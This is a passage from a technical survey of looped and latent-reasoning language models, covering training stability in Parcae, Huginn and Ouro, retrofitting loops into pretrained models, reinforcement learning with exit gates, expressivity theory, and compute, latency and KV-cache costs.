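Here h is the hidden state and e is the output of the opening layers. A controls how much of the old state is kept, B controls how much of the input is added, and R is what the attention and feedforward layers add. R is too complicated to study directly, so the analysis omits it.

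Suppose h, A, B and e are single numbers, with B = 1, e = 3 and h starting at 0. If A is 0.5, the loop produces 3, 4.5, 5.25, approaching 6. If A is 1.5, it produces 3, 7.5, 14.25 and keeps growing. If A is 1, h grows by 3 at every loop.

Some earlier looped models add e to the state, which fixes A at 1. Huginn's method of joining the two vectors lets A take any value during training. In tests without Huginn's extra normalization, the runs that failed were the ones that had learned an A that could stretch the state.

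Parcae gives each entry of the hidden state its own multiplier:

a = exp(−Δ × exp(α))

During training, α can take any value and Δ any positive value, but a always stays between 0 and 1. For example, a is 0.61 when α = 0 and Δ = 0.5. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and a design that tolerates higher rates is easier to train. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates that Prairie and colleagues tried, up to 0.001. The version with Huginn's normalization failed above 0.0004, and the version with neither safeguard failed above 0.0002.

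Even with A limited, the hidden states of the largest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, exploded after about 150,000 steps of smooth training. One of the opening layers had started producing very large outputs, which entered the loop through e. Normalizing e solved the problem.

Prairie and colleagues also changed how training chooses loop counts. They describe Huginn's method as giving every text in a small batch the same count, whereas Parcae draws a separate count for each text. In a model with 350 million parameters, this change cut perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 168 to 18 when the model ran one loop, but only from 10.4 to 10.1 when it ran eight. It made training 1.8% slower.

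The Parcae paper also reports a discrepancy in how Huginn sampled its loop counts. According to the paper, Huginn sampled the number of loops that ran without an error signal, then added eight loops that had one. Huginn would therefore never have trained with fewer than nine loops, which helps explain why it performs so badly with a single loop. Sampling the total count directly improved small Parcae models at 4, 16 and 64 loops and made almost no difference at eight, the average used in training.

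Training with more loops also requires sending the error signal back through more of them. When Prairie and colleagues kept the number of loops in the backward pass fixed, raising the average loop count from 8 to 32 slightly worsened the loss, from 2.453 to 2.458. With the average fixed at 20, extending the backward pass from four loops to twelve improved the loss from 2.500 to 2.474. They now send the error signal back through half the average number of loops, compared with a quarter for Huginn.

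### Running more loops than in training

A looped model can run for longer after training than it ever did during training. For Parcae, Prairie and colleagues found that the loss after T loops follows

L(T) = L∞ + Z × exp(−zT)

L∞ is the lowest loss the model can reach by looping, Z sets the size of the possible improvement, and z sets how quickly the model gets there. One model with 140 million parameters, trained with an average of eight loops, had losses of 3.28, 2.97 and 2.95 after one, four and eight loops. A curve with L∞ = 2.95, Z = 0.83 and z = 0.93 passes through all three:

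| Loops | Gap above the lowest loss | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.327 | 3.28 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 3.08 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 2.97 |
| 8 | 0.0005 | 2.95 |
| 16 | less than 0.000001 | 2.95 |

Each extra loop removes about 60% of the remaining gap, so loops beyond the eighth add almost nothing. Three points can't test a curve with three fitted parameters, but Prairie and colleagues fitted the same formula to models trained with average loop counts from 2 to 12, each run for up to 24 loops. For the 140-million-parameter models, the fitted L∞ differed by an average of 0.16% from the loss at the average training loop count. Gains therefore level off near the average loop count used in training.

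Training with more loops can lower L∞, but the model then needs more loops to reach it. Prairie and colleagues found that the speed of improvement is roughly inversely proportional to the average number of loops used in training. If the example model had been trained with an average of 16 loops, z would be about 0.46, and four loops would leave 16% of Z instead of 2%.

Huginn's higher GSM8K score with 64 loops, about twice its average during training, doesn't necessarily contradict this. That score came from the version with averaged weights, so it doesn't show that loops 33 to 64 helped.

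Huginn was also trained with long runs. Under the sampling rule that Prairie and colleagues describe, about 3% of the loop counts sampled during its training would have been 64 or more. An ordinary Poisson distribution with an average of 8, the kind they used in their comparison with Huginn's design, reaches 16 less than 1% of the time. The measurements also differ. Parcae's curves show the average loss over all tokens, which might hide an improvement on a few hard tokens, even if that improvement could decide whether a GSM8K answer is right.

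Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, found that a model can benefit from running more loops than it used in training. In his task, the model reads a chain such as "Ben passes to Max, Max to Eve and Eve to Kai" and must say who comes three steps after Ben. He trained the model to follow one link per loop. After training on chains of up to 12 links, its accuracy stayed at 70% or above on chains of up to 18 links.

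With a chain of 18 links, the model still has a new link to follow on the 18th loop, whereas most predictions in ordinary text settle after a few loops. Parcae's hidden state is also meant to converge, so extra loops do little harm, but the hidden state in Shapiro's design has to keep changing, and one loop too many takes it past the answer.

Even loops within the trained range can have little effect. When Marchenko and colleagues trained a model with eight passes through a 24-layer block, passes five to eight each changed the loss by about 0.01 or less.

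### Ouro's stages and its exit gate

Marchenko and colleagues describe five stages in Ouro's training:

1. Pretraining with eight passes through the layers
2. Continued pretraining with four passes
3. Training on higher-quality data
4. Training on longer texts
5. Supervised training on worked examples

Ouro's developers reduced the number of passes from eight because the loss spiked. They also halved β, the weight that encourages the exit gate to spread its stopping probabilities evenly.

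The gate can put too much weight on the last pass, but it can also collapse onto the first. If it assigns 97% to the first pass and 1% to each of the other three, the later passes get almost no training signal. An even spread has much higher entropy, so its entropy bonus is larger by 0.06 when β is 0.05 and by 0.18 when β is 0.15. If the rest of the training objective favours stopping early by 0.1, only the higher β gives a large enough bonus to outweigh that advantage.

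Marchenko and colleagues saw this collapse at the start of their training runs. With β at 0.05, the value Ouro used after its first stage, the gate put nearly all its probability on the first pass and had not recovered when they ended the run after 2,267 steps. With β at 0.15, it recovered within about 1,000 steps. Warming up the learning rate (starting it low and raising it gradually) prevented the collapse with β at 0.15.

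After 2,000 steps, the loss was 2.38 in the collapsed run and 2.36 and 2.39 in two runs that had recovered, so a developer who watched only the loss could train an ordinary transformer without noticing.

With these changes, the researchers needed only two stages. They trained their 1.4-billion-parameter model, LoopLM, on 310 billion tokens, using about 3% of the compute of Ouro's schedule. It scores 60.7% on GSM8K after one pass, 76.5% after two, 81.6% after three and 83.3% after four. An unlooped model with the same number of parameters and training data scores 69.1%, so LoopLM is weaker after one pass and better from the second pass on. Ouro-1.4B is better than LoopLM on most tests, but it trained on about 25 times as much text.

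### What a loss at every loop can miss

Applying a loss after every loop trains a model to make usable predictions at each stopping point. Sharma and Vu (2026) show in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* that this training can leave the size of the hidden state uncontrolled.

Language models usually normalize the hidden state before turning it into token scores. The vectors (3, 4) and (300, 400) have the same direction, so after normalization they give the same prediction and the same loss. Training on that prediction therefore doesn't directly penalize the larger vector. But many looped models pass the hidden state to the next loop without normalizing it, so it keeps its full size.

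A large hidden state is hard to redirect. If the state has length 10 and a loop adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, its direction turns by almost 6 degrees. At length 10,000, the same addition turns it by less than a hundredth of a degree. Further loops then hardly change the prediction, which depends only on the state's direction.

Sharma and Vu trained small models with four loops, applying a loss after each loop. The results below are for models with 129 million parameters.

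| Treatment of hidden-state size | Average length after four loops | Perplexity, one loop | Perplexity, four loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalize before every prediction | 56,051 | 4.98 | 4.97 |
| Don't normalize before predictions | 77 | 4.68 | 4.55 |
| Normalize only before the final prediction | 83 | 4.70 | 4.55 |
| Normalize before every prediction, with a penalty on size | 22 | 4.67 | 4.53 |

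With ordinary normalization, the extra loops were nearly useless. The other three methods made them useful and also improved the prediction after the first loop. The penalty, which takes one line of code, adds 0.01 times the average squared size of the hidden states to the loss. The growth of the hidden states served little purpose, since the loss rose by less than 0.006 when Sharma and Vu reset each state to its size after the first loop.

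The models were small and trained only on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers had also removed the normalization between loops that Ouro uses. In the published 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, multiplying the final hidden state by anything from 0.1 to 10 left the loss essentially unchanged, so its predictions are just as insensitive to the hidden state's size. Normalization between loops may still prevent the drift.

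Developers can also apply the loss at selected loops, as *Test-Time Compute Scaling for ASR with Depth-Conditioned Looped Transformers* (2026) does for speech recognition. For example, training might require a 12-loop model to produce a transcript after loops 4, 8 and 12. The other loops can then refine the hidden state without having to support a complete transcript. Huginn constrains the intermediate loops even less, because each training step applies the loss only after the last loop.

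### Adding loops to a finished model

Training a looped model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so several groups have instead added loops to existing models, which is called retrofitting. McLeish and colleagues (2025) divided pretrained models into opening layers, a repeated core and closing layers, as in Huginn. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) trained its models on the prediction made after a randomly chosen number of loops, and the models have no gate for deciding when to stop. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) used a similar method to train OLMo-2 1B with average loop counts of 4, 8 and 32.

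Simply repeating the layers doesn't work well. The first layer of a finished model expects token embeddings, and on the second pass it receives a hidden state from the top of the stack. When Marchenko and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B-Base three times in a row and continued training it, the second and third predictions stayed slightly worse than the first. They fixed this by mixing the original embedding e into the input of each later pass:

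input = w × e + (1 − w) × previous hidden state

The model learns the single number w, which starts at 0.99. The researchers also gave every pass at least 1.7% of the training signal. Without that minimum, the middle pass in one version of the model got too little training signal, and its loss rose to about 10.

After training on 60 billion tokens of selected data, the retrofitted model scored 71.0% on GSM8K with two passes, compared with 66.6% for the original model after the same extra training. On MATH, the retrofitted model scored 53.3% and the original 51.1%. A second training run, on general web text, brought gains of no more than about two points. A third pass added almost nothing.

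Retrofitting seems to bring smaller benefits than training with loops from the start, though the evidence is indirect. LoopLM beat its unlooped counterpart by 14 points on GSM8K, compared with four for the retrofitted Qwen, but it used more passes and different data. In experiments by You and colleagues, adding Ouro-style and Huginn-style loops late in training left a model less accurate than an unlooped one using the same computation, which they suggest is because loops work better when present in pretraining. Neither group trained the same model both ways. In favour of retrofitting, Marchenko and colleagues converted Qwen with less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain the original model.

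Shapiro designed his retrofit to preserve what the model had already learned. He divided the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct into 6 opening layers, a core of 12 and 6 closing layers. With one loop, the new components are inactive and each layer runs once in its original order. From the second loop on, a trained connection combines the hidden state with the output of the opening layers.

Shapiro first trained the model with a target for every loop. In the example with the names, the model had to produce Max after loop one, Eve after loop two and Kai after loop three. Shapiro then graded only the final answer, and the model continued to work one step at a time. Training 6 million added parameters while leaving the original weights unchanged gave 83.8% accuracy, almost the same as the 84.0% from training 180 million. The version with fewer trained parameters was slightly better on chains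 of up to 11 links and worse on longer ones.

A model of the same size that wrote out its steps scored 72%. Most of the difference came from chains of more than 10 links, where it scored 2.5% and the looped model scored 53%. The comparison is narrow because the task was artificial and Shapiro had trained each loop directly for it. The looped model could barely apply the skill to ordinary wording until he also trained it on such wording. He also set the loop count himself because the component meant to choose it had not worked.

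Further training could damage the retrofit. The model learned to follow the chain backwards when that was its only task, getting 63 of 64 problems right. But Shapiro found no way to add this skill without harming either the original skill or the model's general ability. *One Model, Two Paths* (2026) addresses a similar risk by training the same weights to work both in a single pass and with loops.

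### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has done much to improve written reasoning, but it initially helped looped models little. Ouro's developers reported that it did not improve their final model. Marchenko and colleagues point out that the standard methods, GRPO and DAPO, assume that every token goes through the same computation, which is not true in a model with an exit gate. These methods also reward only the outcome of the whole response, so they provide little guidance for individual loops.

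*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* introduced RLTT, which spreads the reward over the predictions from all the loops. Sharma and Vu report that RLTT and a related method, LoopRPT, improved results by giving credit to intermediate hidden states. They caution that these methods may miss properties that don't show in the predictions, such as the size of the hidden state.

Marchenko and colleagues tried RLTT in six runs on LoopLM, and only one clearly helped. That run started from a model that had completed only pretraining and raised its GSM8K score from 35.3% to 47.3%. A run on MATH with a more thoroughly trained model changed its score from 55.7% to 55.2%, which is within the margin of error. The other four runs used a learning rate so low that the model barely changed.

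The researchers attribute the failure on MATH to how often the model was already right. When all eight attempts at a question are correct, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. About 77% of the model's training attempts were correct in the MATH run, compared with about 30% in the successful run. This might also explain Ouro's result, since its developers tried reinforcement learning after extensive supervised training.

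The exit gate caused another failure in a larger model. Leaving out some details, the training objective for each token was

A × Σₜ P(t) log pₜ(token)

where A is positive for an above-average response and negative for a below-average one, P(t) is the probability of stopping at pass t and pₜ is the probability that pass gives the token. Suppose A is −1 and log pₜ is −1.0 at the first pass and −0.5 at the last. Moving all the weight from the last pass to the first raises the objective from 0.5 to 1.0. The model can thus improve its training score on bad responses by abandoning its last pass, without changing what it writes.

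The measurements fit this explanation. The chance of stopping at the last pass fell from 29% to about 3% in 106 steps. Responses grew from about 500 tokens to over 6,000, and many hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The average reward fell from 0.69 in the middle of training to 0.23 at the end.

In a second run, Marchenko and colleagues prevented the reward from changing the stopping probabilities. The last pass kept a share of 28% to 31%, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 25.8% to 74.6%, compared with 41.8% in the first run. On GSM8K, it rose from 36.4% to 79.4%. They also changed several other settings, including the learning-rate schedule and the length limit, so protecting the stopping probabilities may account for only part of the improvement. Both clear successes began with models that had not yet had supervised training on worked examples. Marchenko and colleagues have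 not tested whether a fully trained looped model would improve if its practice problems were hard enough.

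## What hidden steps can compute in theory

Arguments for latent reasoning often begin with how little information a written token carries. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000), while the hidden state used for comparison in Zhu, Peng and colleagues' survey takes up 40,960 bits. For this difference to improve reasoning, the model must fill the extra space with something useful, keep errors from building up between hidden steps, and learn to do both in training. Each part of this argument can be disputed.

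### The bandwidth argument

Each written token carries little information, but attention also passes unwritten information to later positions. A model can also convey more by writing more tokens. A hundred tokens can convey up to 1,700 bits, though they usually convey much less because many are predictable. If a model gives one token a probability of 95% and another 5%, the choice between them conveys about 0.3 bits on average.

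The storage size of a hidden state also overstates how much a later step can read from it. Suppose a model represents a set of k words by adding their embeddings, which are vectors of 2,560 numbers with length 1 and random directions. A word in the set then has an overlap (dot product) of about 1 with the sum, and any other word typically has an overlap of about √(k/2560). With 25 words, this chance overlap is about 0.1, so a simple threshold can almost always recover the set from a vocabulary of 100,000, but with 1,000 words it is about 0.6 and the threshold fails. Specifying a set of 25 words takes about 330 bits, which is as much as 20 tokens can convey but less than 1% of the storage size. Other encodings may hold more.

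Writing a token also removes small errors. Suppose the hidden state after 42 + 20 is slightly off, but 62 is still the most likely token. Once the model writes 62, the next forward pass receives the same embedding as it would have without the error. A continuous thought carries the error into the next step, and if each step enlarges it by 20%, an error of 1% grows to 38% after 20 steps. This growth may be why Geometric Latent Reasoning is limited to short runs of latent steps.

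This correction works only while the error is small. A larger error can change the token to 63, and sampling can pick a wrong token even when the hidden state is good. A model that gets one token in 1,000 wrong has only a 37% chance of writing 1,000 tokens without a mistake, although it may correct a mistake later. Hidden steps can also correct errors if the layers push each hidden state back towards a valid one. But the model has to learn to do this, whereas sampling always returns a valid token.

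Models have difficulty learning to use hidden steps well without examples to copy. Suleymanzade and colleagues note that when training gives feedback only on the end of the reasoning, the hidden steps tend to carry little information or rely on shortcuts.

### What written steps add to a fixed number of layers

Theorists have studied which problems a transformer can solve as its input gets longer while its number of layers stays the same. Suppose five cups stand in a row and each instruction in a list rearranges them. A person would find the final order by applying the instructions one at a time. Theorists widely believe that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can find the final order for every list, however long, without writing intermediate steps.

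This is because such a transformer resembles a shallow circuit. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with input size (for example, as n² or n³). The gates can compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes. Theorists believe the cup problem lies outside TC⁰ but have not proved it.

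In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much written steps add for an input of length n:

| Number of written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most what a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and possibly more |
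| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The cups have 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states can track the current order. A transformer can do the same by writing the order after each instruction. For harder problems, each written token records one step of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer then uses attention to find the symbol last written at the current tape position.

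The proofs assume that numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text, and that attention splits its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. They also require small changes to standard normalization and attention. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help, and they doubt that a large model could run a polynomial number of steps in practice.

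Li and colleagues prove a similar result with fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware. With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, essentially by writing one gate's output at each step. Its embedding size has to grow with log n, where n is the input length, and its weights may differ for each input length. Fixed precision also weakens the transformer without written steps, which cannot take a majority vote over inputs of arbitrary length.

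### Replacing written steps with loops

Looping can provide the same serial computation as a written chain of thought. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a looped model can use m loops to reproduce m tokens of another model's chain of thought. The looped model receives the question followed by m blank tokens, and each loop fills in the next blank with the token the original model would have written. The looped model needs a few more layers and a wider embedding than the original. The proof assumes that questions have a fixed length and that the original model always chooses the most likely token.

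Replacing a 1,000-token chain in this way takes 1,000 loops, far more than the two or four in Nanbeige4.2-3B and Ouro. However, a looped model can often use fewer loops than there are written steps. Saunshi and colleagues also prove that a single layer can solve problems like the cups, with n instructions, in a number of loops proportional to log n. The model combines neighbouring instructions in pairs, as in the earlier example with digits, so 64 instructions take six rounds.

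Results from small trained models match this. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) tested models on sequences of 64 such operations. A looped model scored 0.8% with four loops and 100% with six. A model with written steps scored 0.8% with 16 steps and 100% with 32.

Real looped models usually combine loops with written tokens. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs a model that packs L steps of a written computation into L loops at a single token. If L is 4, the model writes every fourth state, and a 1,000-step computation takes 250 tokens. Each token carries the state from the last loop at one position to the first loop at the next, so the computation can continue indefinitely. The text that attention has to cover is also shorter by a factor of L.

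In an ordinary written chain, every layer can attend to every earlier token. In this looped model, each loop can read only what earlier positions stored during the same loop, so the construction has to store each piece of data at the loop that will read it. Zhou and Lu assume that the KV cache already holds the input this way when generation begins. They don't prove that a model could produce this arrangement by reading a prompt.

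Their construction also prevents errors from building up, because every loop ends with the exact encoding of a valid machine state. The hidden state is therefore as discrete as a written token, and the model benefits from extra serial steps without using the continuous space to represent anything beyond these machine states.

### Several branches in one thought

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, show how a continuous thought could use the extra space. Their problem is to decide which of two places, or vertices, can be reached by following arrows from a starting point. Take the graph

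A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F

and suppose that the model starts at A and has to choose between F and an unconnected vertex, G.

Let V(c) be the set of vertices reachable from the start within c steps, and let u(v) be the embedding of vertex v. Zhu, Hao and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer whose c-th thought is

t(c) = (1/√|V(c)|) Σ u(v), summed over the vertices v in V(c)

where |V(c)| is the number of vertices in the set. Dividing by its square root keeps the length of the thought at 1. This representation is called a superposition.

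| Thought | Vertices it contains | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 1.00 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 |

The model gets from the first thought to the second as follows:

1. In the first layer, attention copies the start and end of each arrow to a marker that follows it in the prompt.
2. In the second layer, the thought attends to arrows that start at any vertex it contains. These are A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, but not E→F.
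3. The model adds the ends of those arrows to the thought, which brings in D and E.
4. The feedforward network removes vertices with very small weights and gives all the others the same weight.

The last step is needed because attention always gives the wrong arrows some weight, so traces of unreachable vertices could otherwise build up over many thoughts. Like sampling, this step corrects small errors, but it keeps all the branches.

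To answer, the model compares the final thought with the two candidates. The overlap is 0.41 for F and zero for G, so it chooses F.

A written chain that follows one path has to choose between B and C. If it chooses B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back to A before trying C, E and F. It can avoid guessing by listing every vertex it discovers, but that takes five entries (B, C, D, E and F), compared with three thoughts.

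Zhu, Hao and colleagues prove that, in general, the number of thoughts needed is the graph's diameter, D, the greatest distance between two connected vertices when measured along the shortest route. In the example, D is three. For written steps, the best result they knew of requires a number of tokens proportional to n², where n is the number of vertices. A graph with 1,000 vertices and a diameter of 10 would therefore need 10 thoughts or on the order of a million written tokens.

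The larger figure, n² written steps, is enough, but nobody had proved that a model needs that many. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* overstates the result by saying that the problem would otherwise require quadratically many steps. If a model can find a new reachable vertex in every forward pass, listing all the reachable vertices takes at most n − 1 entries. Zhu, Hao and colleagues leave a proof of the minimum number of steps to future work.

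The construction also gives each token a direction orthogonal to all the others, so the hidden state needs at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Most language models have fewer. In a 2,560-dimensional state, embeddings for 100,000 tokens have to overlap, which limits how many branches the state can hold reliably. The step count also leaves out computation that grows with the graph, because each thought attends to every arrow in the prompt.

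Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that MUX's thoughts can also carry out this search one round at a time. Researchers disagree about whether trained models use superposition.

### Parallel work and random choices

Xu and Sato extend the comparison to any calculation that a model can break into smaller ones. Consider

((3 + 5) × (2 + 6)) − ((9 − 4) × (7 + 1))

This calculation contains seven operations. A written chain can do them one at a time, in seven steps. A latent model can do the four operations in the inner brackets at once, then both multiplications, then the final subtraction, so it needs three iterations. In this construction, the number of written steps grows with the total number of operations, while the number of hidden iterations grows with the longest chain of operations that depend on one another. The latent model must be wide enough to hold the results of each iteration,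 so its size also grows with the calculation.

They then prove that hidden iterations can solve more problems than the same number of written steps when that number grows like log n or a power of log n, assuming that deeper circuits of the relevant kind are strictly more powerful than shallower ones. The result depends on each token carrying little information. If every token is a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens. A parallel computation can check them all at once and keep the one the model would have written, so the chain adds little power. A large hidden state has too many possible values to check this way.

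Latent models can take fewer steps than written reasoning, but this doesn't let them solve problems that written reasoning never could. A transformer with written reasoning can already solve every polynomial-time problem in a polynomial number of steps.

Written reasoning has a different advantage when random choices help. Suppose a model has to count how many ways of setting a, b, c and d to true or false satisfy "(a and b) or (c and d)". Four settings satisfy each half, but setting all four to true satisfies both, so the answer is 7. A randomized method can estimate this:

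1. Choose one half of the formula at random and set its two variables to true.
2. Choose the other two variables at random.
3. Count the result, unless the second half was chosen and the first half is true as well.
4. Repeat many times and multiply the share of results counted by 8.

On average, the share is 7/8, which gives 7. The same method works on long formulas with too many settings to check one by one, and no fast deterministic method is known for them. A model that writes its reasoning can make the random choices by sampling tokens. Coconut and most looped models sample only the tokens they write, so their hidden steps are deterministic.

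Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can approximate some counts that no deterministic latent model can approximate in a polynomial number of iterations. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) contains an earlier version of this theorem for looped models. Both versions assume that some counting problems have a fast randomized approximation but no fast deterministic one. This assumption is far from certain, because many complexity theorists expect that deterministic algorithms can replace randomized ones without becoming impractically slow, and a strong form of that conjecture would make it false. Even if it is false, the randomized method might still be much simpler and faster.

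In a small experiment, Xu and Sato trained models to produce valid colourings of a graph at random. The model with written steps came closer to choosing all the colourings equally often, while the looped model favoured a small subset.

These limits apply to deterministic hidden steps, so adding randomness can avoid them. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes NF-CoT, which samples each continuous thought from a learned distribution. Adding noise to soft tokens is another way to make random choices without writing them down. Huginn's random starting states don't help, because they are meant not to affect the result.

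### From possible models to trained ones

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Zhou and Lu conjecture that their own kind of model would be hard to train when L is large, because next-token prediction would check only one state in every L and the model would have to learn the hidden ones in between. They have run no experiments.

Training does produce useful loops for some tasks. Saunshi and colleagues trained models to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing any steps. On sums of 32 numbers, one layer used once scored 0%, the same design looped 12 times scored 99.6%, and a model with 12 separate layers scored 100%. On artificial maths problems with up to four levels of dependent calculations, one layer looped eight times matched eight separate layers, at 73.2%. Both tasks have exact rules and an unlimited supply of training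 examples.

The proven limits on transformers without written steps concern inputs that can grow without bound, while a real model has a maximum input length and may have enough layers for every problem it receives. In the proofs, solving a problem also means answering correctly on every input, so a model that fails on rare inputs could still be useful.

Models with the same theoretical power can differ in how easy they are to train. Xu and Sato prove that Coconut and looped transformers can solve the same problems when the number of iterations grows like a power of log n. In their latent reasoning experiments, however, they used only looped models because these were easier to train. On some tasks, they also had to start with easier problems and gradually increase the difficulty.

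## Counting compute, latency and memory

The theoretical results count steps, but one kind of step can require far more resources than another. Claims that latent reasoning is efficient often lump together four quantities: the arithmetic the model does, the time a user waits, the memory that holds the weights, and the memory that holds the KV cache. A method can reduce one of these and increase another.

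### A worked comparison

As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, because the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a sum. Let N be the number of parameters, p the prompt tokens, n the reasoning steps (written tokens or continuous thoughts), a the answer tokens and r the loop count, which is 1 for an unlooped model. Then

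operations ≈ 2N × r × (p + n + a)

passes in sequence = r × (n + a)

cached positions = r × (p + n + a)

The second formula leaves out the prompt because the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel, in the same pass that produces the first output. The third formula counts each position once for every pass that stores keys and values for it.

This example uses a model with 3 billion parameters, a 100-token prompt and a 10-token answer. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 6 GB in every row.

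| Method | Operations (billions) | Passes in sequence | Cached positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 written reasoning tokens | 810 | 35 | 135 |
| 6 continuous thoughts | 696 | 16 | 116 |
| 4 loops over all layers, no reasoning tokens | 2,640 | 40 | 440 |
| 10,000 written reasoning tokens | 60,660 | 10,010 | 10,110 |

The table compares costs only and doesn't assume that the methods are equally accurate.

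Continuous thoughts need fewer than half as many passes as 25 written tokens, but they reduce the arithmetic by only 14%, because processing the prompt takes 600 billion operations either way. Looping uses the most arithmetic of the first three methods because it sends every prompt token through the layers four times, which takes 2,400 of its 2,640 billion operations.

Against 10,000 written tokens, the ranking turns over, and looping needs about one twenty-third of the arithmetic. Looping without written steps takes fewer operations whenever

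n > (r − 1) × (p + a)

In this example, the model has to replace more than 330 written tokens, or more than 30,000 if the prompt contains a 10,000-token document. It starts saving passes after only 30, because the prompt doesn't add to the delay in the same way.

These savings disappear if the looped model also writes out its reasoning, as most released ones do. Four loops over 10,000 written tokens take about 243 trillion operations.

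The cached positions take up memory, but they are also useful. Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, points out that written tokens stay in the context and store intermediate results, while a looped model carries its state in hidden activations. Zhang considers the lasting memory that written tokens provide a central resource for reasoning.

The two-operations rule omits attention to earlier text, which can be as expensive as everything else. For the unlooped 1.7-billion-parameter model in the TaH2 tests, the rule gives 3.4 billion operations per token, but You and colleagues counted 7.04 billion. Attention adds roughly

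4 × layers × width × earlier positions

operations for each token. This model has 28 layers and a width of 2,048, and its answers to competition problems ran to about 28,000 tokens, so a token had some 14,000 earlier positions on average. That adds 3.2 billion operations, which accounts for most of the gap. The 60,660 billion in the table is therefore an underestimate.

The rule also slightly overstates the compute needed for looping, because the embedding and output layers run once per token regardless of the number of loops. Raschka puts these layers at about a quarter of Nanbeige4.2-3B's parameters.

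### Why each loop takes time

To produce one token for one user, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory. Nvidia's H100 can read roughly 3 trillion bytes and do roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second. At those speeds, reading the weights of the 3-billion-parameter model takes 2 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.006 milliseconds. At 2 milliseconds per pass, the computations in the four rows of the table take 70 milliseconds, 32 milliseconds, 80 milliseconds and 20 seconds, respectively.

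Each loop adds latency because the GPU has to read the same weights again. *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) found that the time per token rises linearly with the number of loops. On an H100, each loop of Ouro-1.4B took a minimum of about 5.4 milliseconds and the work outside the loop took 0.4 milliseconds, so four loops take at least 22 milliseconds per token.

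A pass can take much longer than reading the parameters from memory. Reading the 1.2 billion parameters in Ouro's loop should take less than a millisecond. Huginn's loop has more parameters, 1.6 billion, but its fixed time is shorter, at 2.3 milliseconds. Schwethelm and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the layers, since Huginn has four wide ones and Ouro has 24 narrow ones.

Looping saves weight memory. At two bytes per parameter, the 22 layers of Nanbeige4.2-3B take up 6 GB, whereas 44 separate layers of the same size would need 12 GB. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) argues that this matters most on phones and other small devices. In data centres, memory is relatively plentiful, and developers worry more about computation and moving data. With about half the parameters, the paper's looped models beat ordinary transformers of the same depth, even after the weights were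 compressed to lower precision.

### Sharing weights doesn't share the cache

In Nanbeige4.2-3B, the second pass produces different keys and values from the first, so the model has to store both sets. As Raschka notes, its cache is as large as that of a model with 44 separate layers. The memory needed is

cache = 2 × layer applications × key width × bytes per number × positions

where the 2 stands for keys and values. Ouro-1.4B runs 24 layers four times, with keys of 2,048 numbers at two bytes each, which comes to 768 KiB per token. A single 4,096-token conversation takes up 3 GiB, slightly more than the model's weights.

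The loops can share one set of keys and values to save memory. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* reports that sharing halved the cache but consistently reduced the model's gains from looping, so the lab kept separate caches.

Schwethelm and colleagues tested cache sharing in two models, Ouro and Huginn, that had been trained without it. The table shows the cache per token and GSM8K score, with Ouro running four loops and Huginn 16.

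| Cache | Ouro-1.4B | Huginn |
|---|---|---|
| Separate entries for every loop | 768 KiB; 78.1% | 1,402 KiB; 30.9% |
| One entry for the first loop, one for the rest | 384 KiB; 72.4% | 248 KiB; 32.8% |
| One entry, overwritten by each loop | 192 KiB; 0.2% | 165 KiB; 32.5% |

Sharing one entry of keys and values across loops didn't lower Huginn's score, and when the model ran only nine loops, sharing raised it from 12.4% to 25.3%. Ouro's score fell sharply even though its loops also share weights, so shared weights alone don't make the keys and values from different loops interchangeable.

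The Ouro result conflicts with that of the model's developers, who reported 78.9% with a single entry. Schwethelm and colleagues could not reproduce that figure. They suggest that the developers may have shared entries only for generated tokens and kept separate ones for the prompt.

Schwethelm and colleagues report that training with a shared cache recovers most of what Ouro loses. *Memory-Efficient Looped Transformer* describes one such design, MELT, in which each layer keeps one cache for all its loops, so the cache does not grow with the number of loops. A learned gate controls how each loop updates the cache.

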